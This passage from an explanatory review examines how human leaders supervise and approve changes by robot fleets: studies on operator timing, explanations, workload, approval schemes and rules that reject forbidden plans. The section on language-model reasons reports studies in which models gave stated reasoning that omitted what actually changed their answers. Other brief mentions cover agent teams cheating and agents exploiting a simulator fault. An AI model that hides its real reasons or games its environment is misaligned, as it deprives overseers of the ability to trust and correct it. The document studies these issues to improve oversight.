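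Operators could stop the robots, give them a heading, or switch on rules that kept them from getting too close together or too far apart. Each robot received a new heading with a random error, then corrected it by averaging its heading with its neighbours' every two seconds. Each new heading therefore put the robots somewhat out of alignment, and they took time to realign.

Everyone completed three missions. One had no communication delay, one had a 10-second delay in each direction, and one had the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be. In the table, connectedness is zero if the group has split and rises with the number of links between robots.

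| Mission | Targets found | Commands given | Connectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.9 | 27.8 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.7 | 17.8 | 0.111 |
| Delay with predictions | 18.9 | 18.9 | 0.116 |

When communication was delayed, people gave about a third fewer commands and the robots stayed better connected, but people also found fewer targets. Walker and colleagues present the first two results as considerable support for neglect benevolence. The support is indirect, because the experiment compared slow with fast communication rather than patient with impatient operators. Predictions removed most of the harm from the delay, which is the clearer practical result.

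Later work addressed when an operator should give a command. If the operator waits t seconds before giving it, and the robots then need D(t) seconds to reach their new goal, the total time is t + D(t). Waiting helps as long as each extra second reduces D by more than a second. Suppose robots B and C are halfway through a swap. They would need 70 seconds to regroup and reach a new area if ordered there now, but only 45 seconds if the order came 10 seconds later. Waiting would therefore cut the total from 70 seconds to 55.

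*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to send a command. In one demonstration in Sycara's slides, the best moment was 20.6 seconds, and a command at 10.0 seconds was too early. In another, an immediate command split the group and only four robots reached the goal, but all of them reached it when the command came later. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to get close to the best timing and do better when a display shows how near the robots are to agreement.

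Waiting is less wise when the fleet or its operator has wrong information. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019) asked 36 people to help 100 simulated robots, modelled on honeybees, choose the best of several sites. Participants could place beacons that attracted the robots. Some could have eight beacons active at once and others only one.

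With an accurate map, people with one beacon got the robots to the best site in 11 of 12 trials, compared with 6 of 12 for people with eight. When the map showed the wrong quality for most or all sites, the eight-beacon group succeeded in 11 of 12 trials and the one-beacon group in 7. People with more beacons explored more and were more likely to check the map. These differences are not statistically significant individually, but the overall finding is: the best level of influence depends on the quality of the information. The robots also failed to settle on any site more often with eight beacons (7 of 36 trials) than with one (1 of 36).

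A leader whose only objection to a manoeuvre is how it looks should therefore usually let it finish, unless it puts someone at risk. Knowing that A is still working, however, is a good reason to stop C at once. Waiting can be easier if the notice includes a time by which the manoeuvre should be complete, because the leader can then tell a slow start from a failure.

### What operators know and what they think they know

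Psychologists call a person's grasp of events situation awareness. It has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) measured situation awareness in 31 people who used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots find a target. The tablet showed alerts about danger zones, and people marked these zones on a map so that the robots would avoid them.

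The researchers blanked the screen twice during each five-minute task and asked questions about the situation, such as where the active robots were. After the task, people rated their own awareness. Everyone faced three types of danger zone and then repeated all three tasks.

In the second round, people who answered more questions correctly brought the robots closer to the target (a correlation of −0.61 between score and distance). Their ratings of their own awareness had no significant correlation with the distance. Perception and projection were more closely linked to success than understanding was. Wattearachchi and colleagues focused on the second round partly because it had more significant correlations, so the true links may be weaker. The relationship between the two measures of awareness is also unclear, because the published correlation of −0.51 means that people who scored higher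 rated themselves lower, but the paper's text describes the opposite.

A leader's statement that the situation is clear is therefore weak evidence that the leader understands it. Asking the leader a short question, such as "Who is the relay now?", would be a better test.

In the same team's *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), the centre of the group typically finished about 6 metres from the target whether the danger zones were moving or scattered. But people typically lost 7 of the 20 robots to moving zones and only 3.5 to scattered ones. A display that showed only the distance to the target would have hidden the difference in losses. The team tested a single interface, so the study does not show which design works best.

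### "Why C and not B?"

Other researchers have asked what an explanation should contain. *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (2023) reports a questionnaire in which 26 swarm experts explained swarm behaviours and failures and listed the questions they would ask to debug a swarm. A mission leader may want different explanations than experts who build swarms, and the paper recommends further studies with other groups.

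People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation compares the fleet's choice with that alternative, answering questions like "Why C and not B?" It covers only the factors that made the difference, as people tend to do when they explain things to one another.

Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *'Why didn't you allocate this task to them?'*, developed such explanations for a program that divides tasks among people. The program simulates a negotiation in which people take turns proposing a division of the work, and the others accept it or hold out for a better one. Anyone who thinks the result is unfair can propose an alternative. The program then simulates the negotiation that would follow, using everyone's true costs, and shows that the objector would end up no better off.

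In one test, students who objected to the division of a class project rated the simulated negotiation 4.4 out of 5 for how convincing it was as an explanation. They gave 3.4 to a full list of costs and 2.8 to a bare statement that the others would refuse, but found both easier to understand than the negotiation. The averages come from small groups, since this test and a similar one about cooking had 38 participants in total, and only those who objected rated the explanations.

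Zahedi and colleagues also prove that their program can always answer an objection in this way, assuming its costs are correct. If the costs are wrong, the program can defend a bad decision just as convincingly, so persuasiveness is a poor way for a mission leader to judge an explanation.

*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) allows for such errors in a system for mixed robot teams. The user asks why a robot does not have a particular task. The program builds a plan that gives the robot that task, works out the new schedule and routes, and reports whether the plan is possible and which times change by more than about 10%. In one example, the explanation for a large time difference gave the speeds in the program's data as 40 metres a second for an ambulance and 4 for a dump truck. The ambulance's real speed was 8, so the comparison exposed a mistake in the data.

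In a test of the system, 22 people each reviewed six rescue plans for four robots and seven tasks. Four of the plans were each based on data with five errors. People who received the system's explanations corrected 63% of the errors, compared with 30% for people who received tables from an earlier method. The first group also made fewer unnecessary corrections (1.3 on average, compared with 5.2).

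But people with the new explanations correctly judged whether the final plan was right only 18% of the time, and people with the tables only 23%. So an explanation can help a leader find mistakes without showing whether any remain.

A leader might ask why drone C should deliver the supplies instead of drone B. If B delivered them and C stayed on the relay, the survey would go undone and the score would be 12 instead of 17. Asking why not leave both drones where they are is more revealing, because that option scores 15. A gain of 2 points is small enough to make a leader wonder what the score omits, and the comparison can't show that.

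### Explaining a learned policy

A mission leader can use a planner to see what changed and why because engineers wrote down the costs and rules it uses. A trained neural network contains no list of reasons, but engineers can study its behaviour through summaries, simpler models and replays.

A summary is a selection of moments from recorded missions. For example, a program might choose the moments when the policy's estimated score for its chosen action was much higher than for the alternatives. Ten clips of C leaving the relay would give the leader a quick idea of when it does so. But a selection based on the policy's own estimates will miss serious mistakes made when the estimated scores differed little.

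Any short selection also leaves things out. Sycara describes a program that picks the camera images that show the most new ground. It reduced six 15-minute videos to ten still pictures with about 70% of the coverage, and operators made fewer errors with the pictures than with live video. However, a survivor could be in the roughly 30% that the pictures don't show.

Engineers can also train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the policy. A surrogate for C might be a short decision tree with a rule such as "leave the relay if A has been silent for 3 minutes and the battery is above 40%". A leader can read this rule, but the network may not follow it. If C leaves the relay in 2% of recorded moments, a surrogate with the single rule "stay on the relay" would match the policy 98% of the time and miss the only behaviour the leader asked about. Engineers should therefore report how well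 a surrogate matches the policy when a role changes, as well as overall.

Replay tests causes more directly. Engineers load the recorded situation into a simulator, change one detail and run the policy again. If C still leaves the relay when A's messages continue, A's silence was not necessary for the change. Replay can miss a cause when another cause would have produced the same result. If A's silence and an urgent request for supplies are each enough to make C leave, removing only one has no effect, and an engineer might wrongly dismiss both. The altered situation may also be unlike anything in training, and the simulator may have faults, like the one that let agents surf on boxes.

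### Reasons given by language models

A language-model agent can answer "why?" in plain words. In an early example, *LLM2Swarm* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2024) connected each robot in a simulated swarm to its own copy of GPT-4o. The robots wandered across a field to find out whether it held more weeds or more crops, and their instructions encouraged them to discuss anything unusual.

When the researchers disabled the robots' wheels, the robots reported that their positions were not changing and suggested a fault in movement or sensing. When one robot could detect only weeds, the others pointed out the discrepancy. Robots that found injured people asked for human help. An operator could also ask a robot to summarize the swarm's work. The researchers demonstrated these behaviors but did not publish success rates.

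Strobel and colleagues argue that messages in plain language make the robots' interactions more transparent and let operators audit their decisions. But they instructed the robots not to display intermediate thoughts, so an operator could read what the robots told one another but not how each model arrived at it. The message about the wheels was useful because anyone could check it against the robot's coordinates. Descriptions of a group's behaviour need checking too. In a separate test, the researchers gave ChatGPT-4o a video of robots moving at random, and it wrongly concluded that they were flocking.

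A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and gave reasons that did not mention the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar test with hints hidden in the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

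Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, and the tests used exam-style questions instead of robot missions, so the percentages may not apply to a current fleet. The method still applies, because it compares a model's behaviour with and without the suspected cause. Vaid likewise tested agents with and without one sentence in their instructions, and traced much of the cheating in teams of agents to that sentence.

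Suppose C is a language-model agent and gives A's breakdown as its reason for leaving the relay. Engineers can rerun C's decision ten times with A silent and ten times with A's messages restored. If C leaves nine times when A is silent and once when the messages are restored, the evidence supports its stated reason. If it leaves nine times and eight times, something else probably caused the move. Engineers need several runs because a language model may choose differently each time.

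### Which claims to check

A leader can check most of the notice about C without relying on C's own account.

| Claim | Check | What the check may miss |
|---|---|---|
| C is leaving the relay and B is continuing its survey | Compare the task list with both drones' latest positions | Movement since the last position report |
| A's silence triggered the change | Read the message log, then replay the decision with A's messages restored | Another cause that would have been enough on its own |
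| A has broken down | Look at A's last reports, or send B to look | A fault that A's sensors and B's camera cannot detect |
| B may lose its link | Measure B's signal and simulate the radio network without C | Rubble that is not on the map |
| The score will rise from 15 to 17 | Recalculate it with C's current battery level | Anything the score leaves out |
| C can return until 14:36 | Simulate the return flight with current wind and battery | A sudden change in conditions |

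The mission leader should check positions and roles first, since a program can compare them in seconds. The leader should then check the score before 14:36, while C can still turn back easily. If C's battery has run down since it made its bid, the gain may already have become a loss, as in the earlier example of an out-of-date bid. Replays take longer and are better suited to tests before launch and investigations afterwards. Logs are useful for all of this only if separate software records the sensor readings, messages and commands as they occur, because a log written by C may just repeat C's explanation.

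## Does asking a human to approve changes improve the result?

In the experiments that come closest to an answer, people who corrected a fleet's plans and told it where to look improved its search by up to 50%. They were compared with an operator who approved every plan unchanged, so the improvement measures the value of human guidance, not of approval itself.

### Consent, exception and the leader's time

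Under approval by consent, a change takes effect only after a human accepts it, while under approval by exception it takes effect unless a human stops it. For example, a fleet might notify its leader that drone C will leave the radio relay at 14:32 to deliver supplies. If the fleet needs consent and the leader is busy for five minutes, the supplies arrive five minutes late. If the fleet works by exception and allows one minute for objections, C leaves at 14:33 even if nobody has read the notice. C may then leave the relay empty to cover for a ground robot that had only lost radio contact.

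Both drawbacks get worse when the leader loses contact with the fleet. A fleet that needs consent cannot change its plan until the link returns. A fleet that works by exception goes ahead with a change unless it receives an objection, so it will proceed even if the leader tried to object.

Suppose a fleet proposes 40 changes during a mission. It loses one point each time it waits for consent, and 30 points for each of two bad changes if they go ahead. If the leader catches both when asked, the fleet loses 40 points under consent. Under exception, where changes go ahead unless the leader stops them, it loses 60 points if the leader misses both bad changes, but only 30 if the leader stops one. Consent also doesn't guarantee that the leader will catch every error, since people can correct a plan and still misjudge whether it is right, as participants in the study by Schneider and colleagues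 usually did.

Reviewing changes also takes the leader's time. If each request takes a minute to review and the fleet sends 40 an hour, the leader spends 40 minutes of every hour on them. At 80 requests an hour, the leader can review at most 60, leaving 20 unreviewed every hour. Those requests pile up while robots wait if each change needs the leader's approval (consent), or take effect unseen if changes go ahead unless the leader objects (exception).

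The practical limit is lower than 60 requests an hour. Cummings and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators' performance dropped significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time, or 42 minutes an hour. At one minute per request, a leader with 40 requests to review each hour is almost at that limit before doing anything else. If other work takes 15 minutes an hour, the leader can review only 27 requests before reaching it.

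Requests also tend to bunch. If they arrive at random and one person reviews them in order, the average wait before a review starts is ρs/(2(1 − ρ)), where s is the time per review and ρ is the share of the leader's time spent on reviews. At 40 one-minute requests an hour, ρ is 2/3 and the average wait is one minute. At 54 an hour, ρ is 0.9 and the average wait is 4.5 minutes. C can turn back easily only until 14:36, four minutes after the notice, so a leader receiving 54 requests an hour would typically read the notice too late.

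### The OPS-USERS experiments

Cummings and colleagues tested their planner in a simulator called OPS-USERS. One operator supervises two unarmed drones, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The vehicles search for moving targets, track the ones they find and destroy hostile ones. The operator identifies each target, approves every weapon launch and can add areas to search.

The operator also has to approve the list of tasks, but not who does them. The vehicles divide the approved tasks among themselves using CBBA and can swap them without asking. In the example fleet, the leader would approve a supply delivery but wouldn't be asked whether B or C should make it.

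When the planner has a better plan, a button lights up and a sound plays. The operator can compare the current and proposed plans as two coloured shapes, where more colour means more area searched and more tasks done. A third shape shows the operator's own version. The operator can drag a task into it, and the planner either works out a new schedule or rejects the task if no vehicle has enough time or fuel.

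In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) varied how often operators received these prompts. Each of 31 participants completed three ten-minute missions, with prompts about every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The planner could usually find an improvement every 10 seconds, so the researchers held plans back to keep to these intervals. Rapid replanning increased workload and worsened performance.

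All 31 participants had instructions to review plans when prompted, but only 9 did so consistently. Those 9 performed better than the other 22, who ignored some or all of the prompts. They also played more video games than average, so reviewing plans may not fully explain their better results.

In their 2012 paper, Cummings and colleagues compared these 9 people with a single operator who acted as a perfectly obedient human. In 27 missions, this operator accepted every plan, usually within half a second, and never added a search area. The 9 participants changed about 30% of the plans.

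| Measure | Result of the 9 participants compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time that targets were tracked | No measurable difference |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

Each vehicle planned only four waypoints ahead because the computing time for a search path grows exponentially with its length. It could therefore overlook a distant area that had not been searched. Operators helped with the search because they could see such areas on the map and send vehicles there.

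People had little room to improve tracking, because it required fast calculations about several moving targets at once and the planner already kept track of targets 79% to 99% of the time. They also had little room to improve how targets were destroyed, because the armed drone followed a hostile target until the operator gave the order to fire. A human gave that order in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't show whether human approval to fire prevented any mistakes.

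The 50% figure also comes from the best third of the participants. Less cooperative operators might add less, and Cummings and colleagues cite evidence that people who refuse to work with the planner can make the whole system perform worse.

Prompts every 45 seconds amount to 80 an hour, too many to review at a minute each. The participants could keep up because they reviewed plans much faster. They were busy for 44% of the mission on average, which leaves at most about 20 seconds per plan even if they spent all of that time reviewing. That may be enough to compare two coloured shapes, but not to find out whether ground robot A has really broken down.

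The simulator did not model vehicle faults, so no vehicle could fail or be destroyed, and the planner assumed that vehicles would carry out their tasks as expected. People might be more useful when faults occur, since they can consider explanations that the planner leaves out. But they would also have more to check, and the experiments cannot show which effect would be larger.

### Giving operators more control over the planner

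Letting operators set the rate of prompts themselves might remedy bad timing. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 people a dial to do this. Each person completed three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They could choose any interval from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off.

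People used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, but the starting rate still influenced their choices. The time-weighted average intervals between prompts were 65, 70 and 102 seconds for the three starting rates. Workload no longer differed between the three conditions as it had in the earlier experiment, so the dial seems to have helped people manage it, but it did not improve overall performance. People found the fewest targets and tracked them least well in missions that started with prompts every 30 seconds.

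The reason is unclear, because the starting rate had no significant effect on how often people opened the plans. Frequent alerts may have distracted them even when they didn't respond. A designer cannot leave the choice entirely to operators, since the default affects the result.

The best replanning rate also depends on the goal. Maere, Clare and Cummings found that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking (*Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*).

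Another experiment let operators change the planner's goals. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues divided 30 people into three groups. One group used a planner with fixed goals. The second could choose one priority at a time from five: covering area, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. The third could choose any combination of these. Everyone completed two 20-minute missions, one with constant instructions and one with instructions that changed every five minutes.

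The groups did not differ significantly in area searched, targets found, tracking or targets destroyed. But people who could combine priorities answered questions about the mission more accurately than either of the other groups, and rated their own performance and confidence higher.

The group limited to one priority found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the main instruction was to search. But three of its ten members destroyed a hostile target while the instructions forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. The group had to switch priorities an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for the group that could combine them, and the researchers suspect that this made mistakes more likely.

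The simulator required the operator to approve every weapon launch, so all three people approved the forbidden attacks themselves. Human approval can stop a planner's error only if the operator remembers the rules and applies them.

### One commander and about 100 vehicles

The OPS-USERS operators had four vehicles, but DARPA's OFFSET programme tested whether one person could supervise a far larger mixed fleet in mock towns at US Army training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the workload of two commanders in one team during the final exercise in November 2021. On the main days, the team had roughly 80 to 90 physical vehicles, mostly drones with some ground robots, plus simulated ones.

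The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town and used a menu to choose plays such as surveying a building, surrounding it or exploring its interior. A central program normally picked nearby vehicles with suitable equipment, but the commander could also select them individually. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

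The team prepared much of the mission in advance, writing plans with several phases, testing them in a simulator and loading them at the start of a shift. The first phase usually gathered information, the second acted on it to find an important target, and the third secured the target. The commander decided when to start each phase. Drones with low batteries could hand over to others automatically.

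One commander said there was no real way to change the structure of a plan during the mission. The commanders usually issued extra plays instead when new information arrived. The fleet did not propose new plans and wait for approval, so the exercise is evidence about how much one person can supervise, not about whether approval improves decisions.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and surrounding noise, and neural networks used these readings to estimate mental, physical, listening and speaking workload. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used an average value for visual workload from a model of a different task. They did the same for speaking workload when speech data were missing.

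The total score was 100 × (measured workload + assumed workload)/70.4, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. The assumed workload can determine whether a score reaches that threshold. If the measured workload is 30, an assumed workload of 12 gives a score of 59.7, while 13 gives 61.1.

Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3%, reached the overload threshold. They occurred in eight of the shifts, and the longest continuous period at or above the threshold lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. The average over whole shifts is reassuring, but a leader may have to make the most important decisions during these peaks.

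In one busy period, the team launched as many vehicles as possible at once, and many of them blocked one another near the launch area. The commander would normally have given them time to sort this out themselves, but visitors were watching that day, so the commander began issuing new plays early to get them moving. During this 35-minute period, 16% of the estimates showed overload, compared with 5% in the rest of the shift. A later peak came as the commander tried to work out which vehicles were still active and which drones needed new batteries.

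The longest overload occurred the next day, when the radio network kept failing in strong winds. Later in that shift, some drones fell from the sky while the commander had no up-to-date positions for the fleet and could not immediately order the others back. During another network problem, the commanders had to give orders based on positions at least half a minute old, which one of them called "flying blind". A leader most needs to judge changes carefully in conditions like these, but the OPS-USERS experiments did not include any.

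Both commanders also found it hard to select vehicles one by one. In an early shift with real and simulated vehicles, the automatic selection could choose either kind, so one commander had to pick out only simulated drones, knowing that a mistake might launch a real one near the safety crew. Approving each robot's assignment could place a similar burden on a leader.

The estimates have other weaknesses. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, so it probably inflated the estimates of physical workload. The noise meter also malfunctioned, and the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values based on the valid ones.

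A mission leader also cannot assume that any one person could do the same. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and told the commander what the team needed. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided the human work into five roles. Its commander set the objectives and adjusted the plan, while a separate operator turned the plan into orders for the fleet.

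The figure of 100 also needs qualifying. On the visitors' day, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles over the whole shift, but some were simulated and they were not all active at the same time. In the shift with the most physical vehicles, the two commanders shared the work.

### Newer studies and new strategies

Fleet size can change quickly when robots fail or join. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied how such changes affect an operator's workload in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. In two experiments with 34 people in total, participants watched seven-second clips of coloured drones flying across a map. One drone disappeared partway through, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

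The first experiment changed the number of drones by two at a time, and the second changed it by 4 to 16. Compared with no change, people tended to report the same or a higher workload after a small decrease, and the same or a lower one after a small increase. Both patterns disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, and people became less accurate after increases and more accurate after decreases. A leader who has just lost a robot may therefore not feel less busy. But Hunt and colleagues call the effects of small changes modest, and the task in the experiments, spotting a missing colour, is much simpler than judging a new plan.

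Language-model planners make that job harder because they can propose combinations that no designer listed. CoMuRoS, the system whose robots recovered a dropped object, in effect used approval by exception. However, its trials did not test whether a person watching would catch a faulty plan in time.

None of these studies tested a person's ability to approve a truly new strategy. The OPS-USERS operators reviewed schedules made up of familiar tasks, the OFFSET commanders chose plays from a library, and the participants in Hunt and colleagues' experiments had no plans to approve. A leader who sees drone C start to scout ahead of ground robot A would instead have to judge whether the manoeuvre works outside the simulator where C learned it, and a quick comparison of two schedules offers no evidence about that.

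A direct test could show operators a mix of useful and harmful strategies they had never seen before. In one harmful strategy, C's scouting might leave a search strip empty. Half the operators would have to approve each strategy before it began, and the other half could only object before a deadline. Researchers could then count the harmful strategies that went ahead, the useful ones that operators blocked and the minutes each group lost.

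## How can changes be approved in advance and kept within limits?

A mission leader can decide before launch which kinds of change a fleet may make on its own, which it must report, which it must ask about and which it may never make. The leader then has fewer requests to judge during the mission, and much of the judging happens while engineers can still run tests and nobody is waiting for supplies. The hard part is keeping the fleet to this list when it finds a strategy nobody described beforehand.

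### Four classes of change

The table sorts changes for the warehouse fleet. The time limits are invented, and a real team would set its own.

| Class | Can the fleet undo it? | Worst plausible harm | Required roles | Closest test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May make | Within 2 minutes | Wasted time or battery power | All stay with the same agents | Same behaviour in the field | C finishes B's search strip |
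| Must report | Within 10 minutes | Repairable damage to a robot | One passes to another agent without a gap | Same behaviour in the field, in other conditions | B takes over the relay before C leaves it |
| Must ask first | Later, or not at all | Loss of a robot, or a late rescue | One stands empty | Simulator only, or none | C leaves the relay empty to deliver supplies |
| May never make | It would disable the leader's stop command | Serious injury to a person | No agent would keep a link to the leader | The behaviour failed a safety test | A crosses a floor marked as unsafe |

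Each change belongs in the strictest class that any column gives it. The fleet must ask before C leaves the relay to deliver supplies, because this would leave the relay empty. Otherwise the fleet could go ahead, since C can at first turn back within 2 minutes. The fleet must also ask before C scouts ahead of A, because C learned to do this in a simulator, even though the scouting is easy to stop. After successful field trials, the leader could let the fleet scout and only report it.

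Engineers could use the novelty score from Mattson and Brown's search to judge how far a behaviour is from anything tested. A flight path unlike any in the test records would then trigger a question to the leader. The measure is imperfect, because two similar paths can have very different effects.

A series of small changes can also bypass the table. If relay drone B follows A 10 metres at a time, each move is minor and easy to undo, but 20 moves take B 200 metres from its post. The fleet therefore has to compare its current arrangement with the last one the leader approved, not with the arrangement a minute earlier.

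### Expiry, lost contact and a way back

An approval that suits one situation may do harm in the next, so it needs to expire. It can expire after a set time, such as ten minutes for a radio chain, or at an event, such as A's next message. When an approval expires, the fleet asks for an extension. If no answer comes, the fleet returns to the last arrangement the leader approved without a time limit.

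The simplest rule for lost contact is to treat silence as a refusal. The fleet keeps making changes in the first two classes, stores its reports for later and makes no change that needs an answer. Each agent also needs a safe default. Miller (2014) mentions, in *Trust and Delegation*, drones that return to a set point when they lose the control signal. This suits a survey drone but not the relay, because C would also cut off A and B if it flew home after losing the leader's signal. C could instead hold its position until it has just enough power left to fly home.

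Reversing a change takes resources that the fleet has to set aside beforehand. Suppose C needs 9 minutes of battery power to deliver the supplies, 4 to return to the relay and 6 to fly home from there. With 25 minutes left before the delivery, C could return and relay for 6 minutes before flying home. With 18 minutes left, it could not return to the relay and still get home, so the change would be irreversible in practice.

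### Plays that the leader chooses

Sports teams approve their moves in advance by practising plays. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) applies this idea to uncrewed aircraft. The human leader and the machines share a model of the work, with levels from whole missions down to single actions, and the leader can give orders at any level.

A play sets a goal and a limited range of methods for reaching it. Miller's example is the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which many players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The players can carry out the play in endless ways, but it doesn't allow them to run with the ball instead of passing, even if running would gain as much ground. A leader who calls a play approves every version of it without reviewing each one.

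Miller's *Delegation Architectures* lists five ways to give such orders. The leader can set a goal, give a full or partial plan, forbid certain actions or states, require others, or state priorities for the machines to weigh. With the first four, the machines must comply or report that they can't. In a prototype for planning air missions, the leader had to choose a type of mission and four places, such as the target and the home base. A planning program could then fill in the rest, so as few as five selections produced a workable plan for several aircraft.

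In the warehouse district, the leader might approve a play called "lead A through the streets". C could choose its own height, route and timing, which leaves room for the scouting it learned. The play could also forbid flight below 6 metres and require another drone to sweep C's strip. If B's battery ran too low to sweep the strip, the fleet would have to report that it could no longer carry out the play, rather than let C keep scouting.

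*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) tested a simple version of this approach in the RoboFlag experiments. People supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, manual control or both, and the flexible interface improved the system's performance. Designers had already automated the plays, so the experiments support choosing among known methods but didn't test approving new ones.

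### Human bids that outrank robots' bids

A leader may want to change one assignment without taking over the whole plan. I-CBBA, an extension of CBBA by Guillet and colleagues, lets a person bid on a robot's behalf. Each bid has a priority level, which in their example is 0 for robots and 1 for the operator. If there are two bids for the same robot and task, the fleet keeps the one with the higher priority. The operator's bid therefore replaces the robot's own bid, but it still has to compete with the bids for other robots in the usual way.

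In the paper's earthquake scenario, the operator wants a light drone, B or C, to enter the weakened building instead of the heavy ground robot, A. For the supplies task, A bids 10, B bids 6 and C bids 8. The operator could give B the task by raising its bid to 11. The operator could also multiply both drones' bids by ten, to 60 and 80, which would still let the auction choose between the drones, and C would win.

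Guillet and colleagues tested the method in 880 simulated runs with four robots and 50 tasks. A program played the operator; it knew beforehand what further work some sites would need and bid for the robots with the right skill. When it intervened on every task, total delays fell by about 24% to 30% in three of the four mission types. In the fourth, 39 of the 40 follow-up jobs needed the same skill, and the fleet had 17% less delay without any intervention, because the interventions left some robots underused. Intervening also increased the number of messages. The simulated operator was never mistaken or distracted, so a real person's interventions would probably help less.

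The same mechanism can keep the relay in place after A fails. Without A, the auction gave B the survey and sent C to deliver supplies. Suppose the leader raises C's bid for the relay from 6 to 12. That is now C's highest bid and is above B's relay bid of 5, so C stays on the relay and B keeps the survey. Each drone can hold only one task, so the supplies have to wait.

| | Without the override | With the override |
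|---|---|---|
| B | Survey (9) | Survey (9) |
| C | Supplies (8) | Relay (6, raised to 12) |
| Left undone | Relay | Supplies |
| Total in original bids | 17 | 15 |

The auction program would record 21 points with the override, but 6 of them only hold C in place and don't represent additional work. Under the original bids, the total falls from 17 to 15.

Keeping C as a relay may still be the right choice, despite the lower total. B's survey is worth 9 points only if the pictures arrive. If the chance of losing them without a relay is q, sending C away yields 17 − 9q points on average, which is less than 15 once q exceeds about 22%. A may also be silent but still carrying the supplies, in which case C's delivery adds nothing. If the chance of this is above 25%, C should stay even if B's link is certain to hold, because at 25% the average for sending C is 17 − 8 × 0.25 = 15. The leader may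 know something that affects these chances, such as a thick wall along A's route. The leader may also be wrong, in which case people wait for medical supplies without any benefit.

How the leader words the override also affects what happens if C later breaks down. If the override raises only C's relay bid, B will carry on with its survey instead of taking over the relay. Multiplying both drones' relay bids by ten, to 50 and 60, produces the same assignment at first, but B would take over the relay if C failed.

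I-CBBA also shows why overrides need an expiry time. If the fleet loses contact with the operator, the last override stays in force because the robots lack the priority to replace it. C could keep relaying after A and B have left the area. Guillet and colleagues mention conditional overrides as a possible refinement. For example, the leader's bid of 12 could lapse after ten minutes, or as soon as A reports.

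Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, hypothesise that the more influence an operator has over a swarm, the less well the swarm tolerates faults, because a person who decides everything becomes a single point of failure. They recommend that robots treat human input as extra information. In *HMCF* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), each robot's language-model agent checks whether a reassigned task is feasible before the robot starts it, even if a person ordered it. Such a check could stop a leader from sending out a drone whose battery is too low, but the leader needs a way to override the agent when it is wrong.

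### Rules that reject forbidden plans

When a language model writes the plans, a separate program can check them against formal rules. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write the rules in linear temporal logic. Their rules for responding to events have the form □(event → ◇response), which means that whenever the event occurs, the response must eventually follow.

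The program turns each formula into an automaton, a diagram of stages joined by arrows, where each arrow stands for a permitted task. It accepts a plan only if the plan follows the arrows from the first stage to a final stage. The diagram for "clear the doorway, then deliver the supplies" has three stages and two arrows. No arrow for the delivery leaves the first stage, so the program rejects any plan that begins with the delivery.

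A language model then breaks each task into steps, and an optimisation program assigns the steps to robots. During the mission, a monitor tracks the current stage and how many arrows separate it from a finished stage. If no path to a finished stage remains, the fleet can no longer complete the mission within the rules.

In a simulated chemical plant, 40 robots with one operator handled 41 tasks and 155 steps in 11 minutes without breaking any ordering rules. In a test with more tasks, the system completed 96% of them, compared with 76% for the best of seven other planners. It finished 72.6 tasks on average, and the next-best planner finished 31.3.

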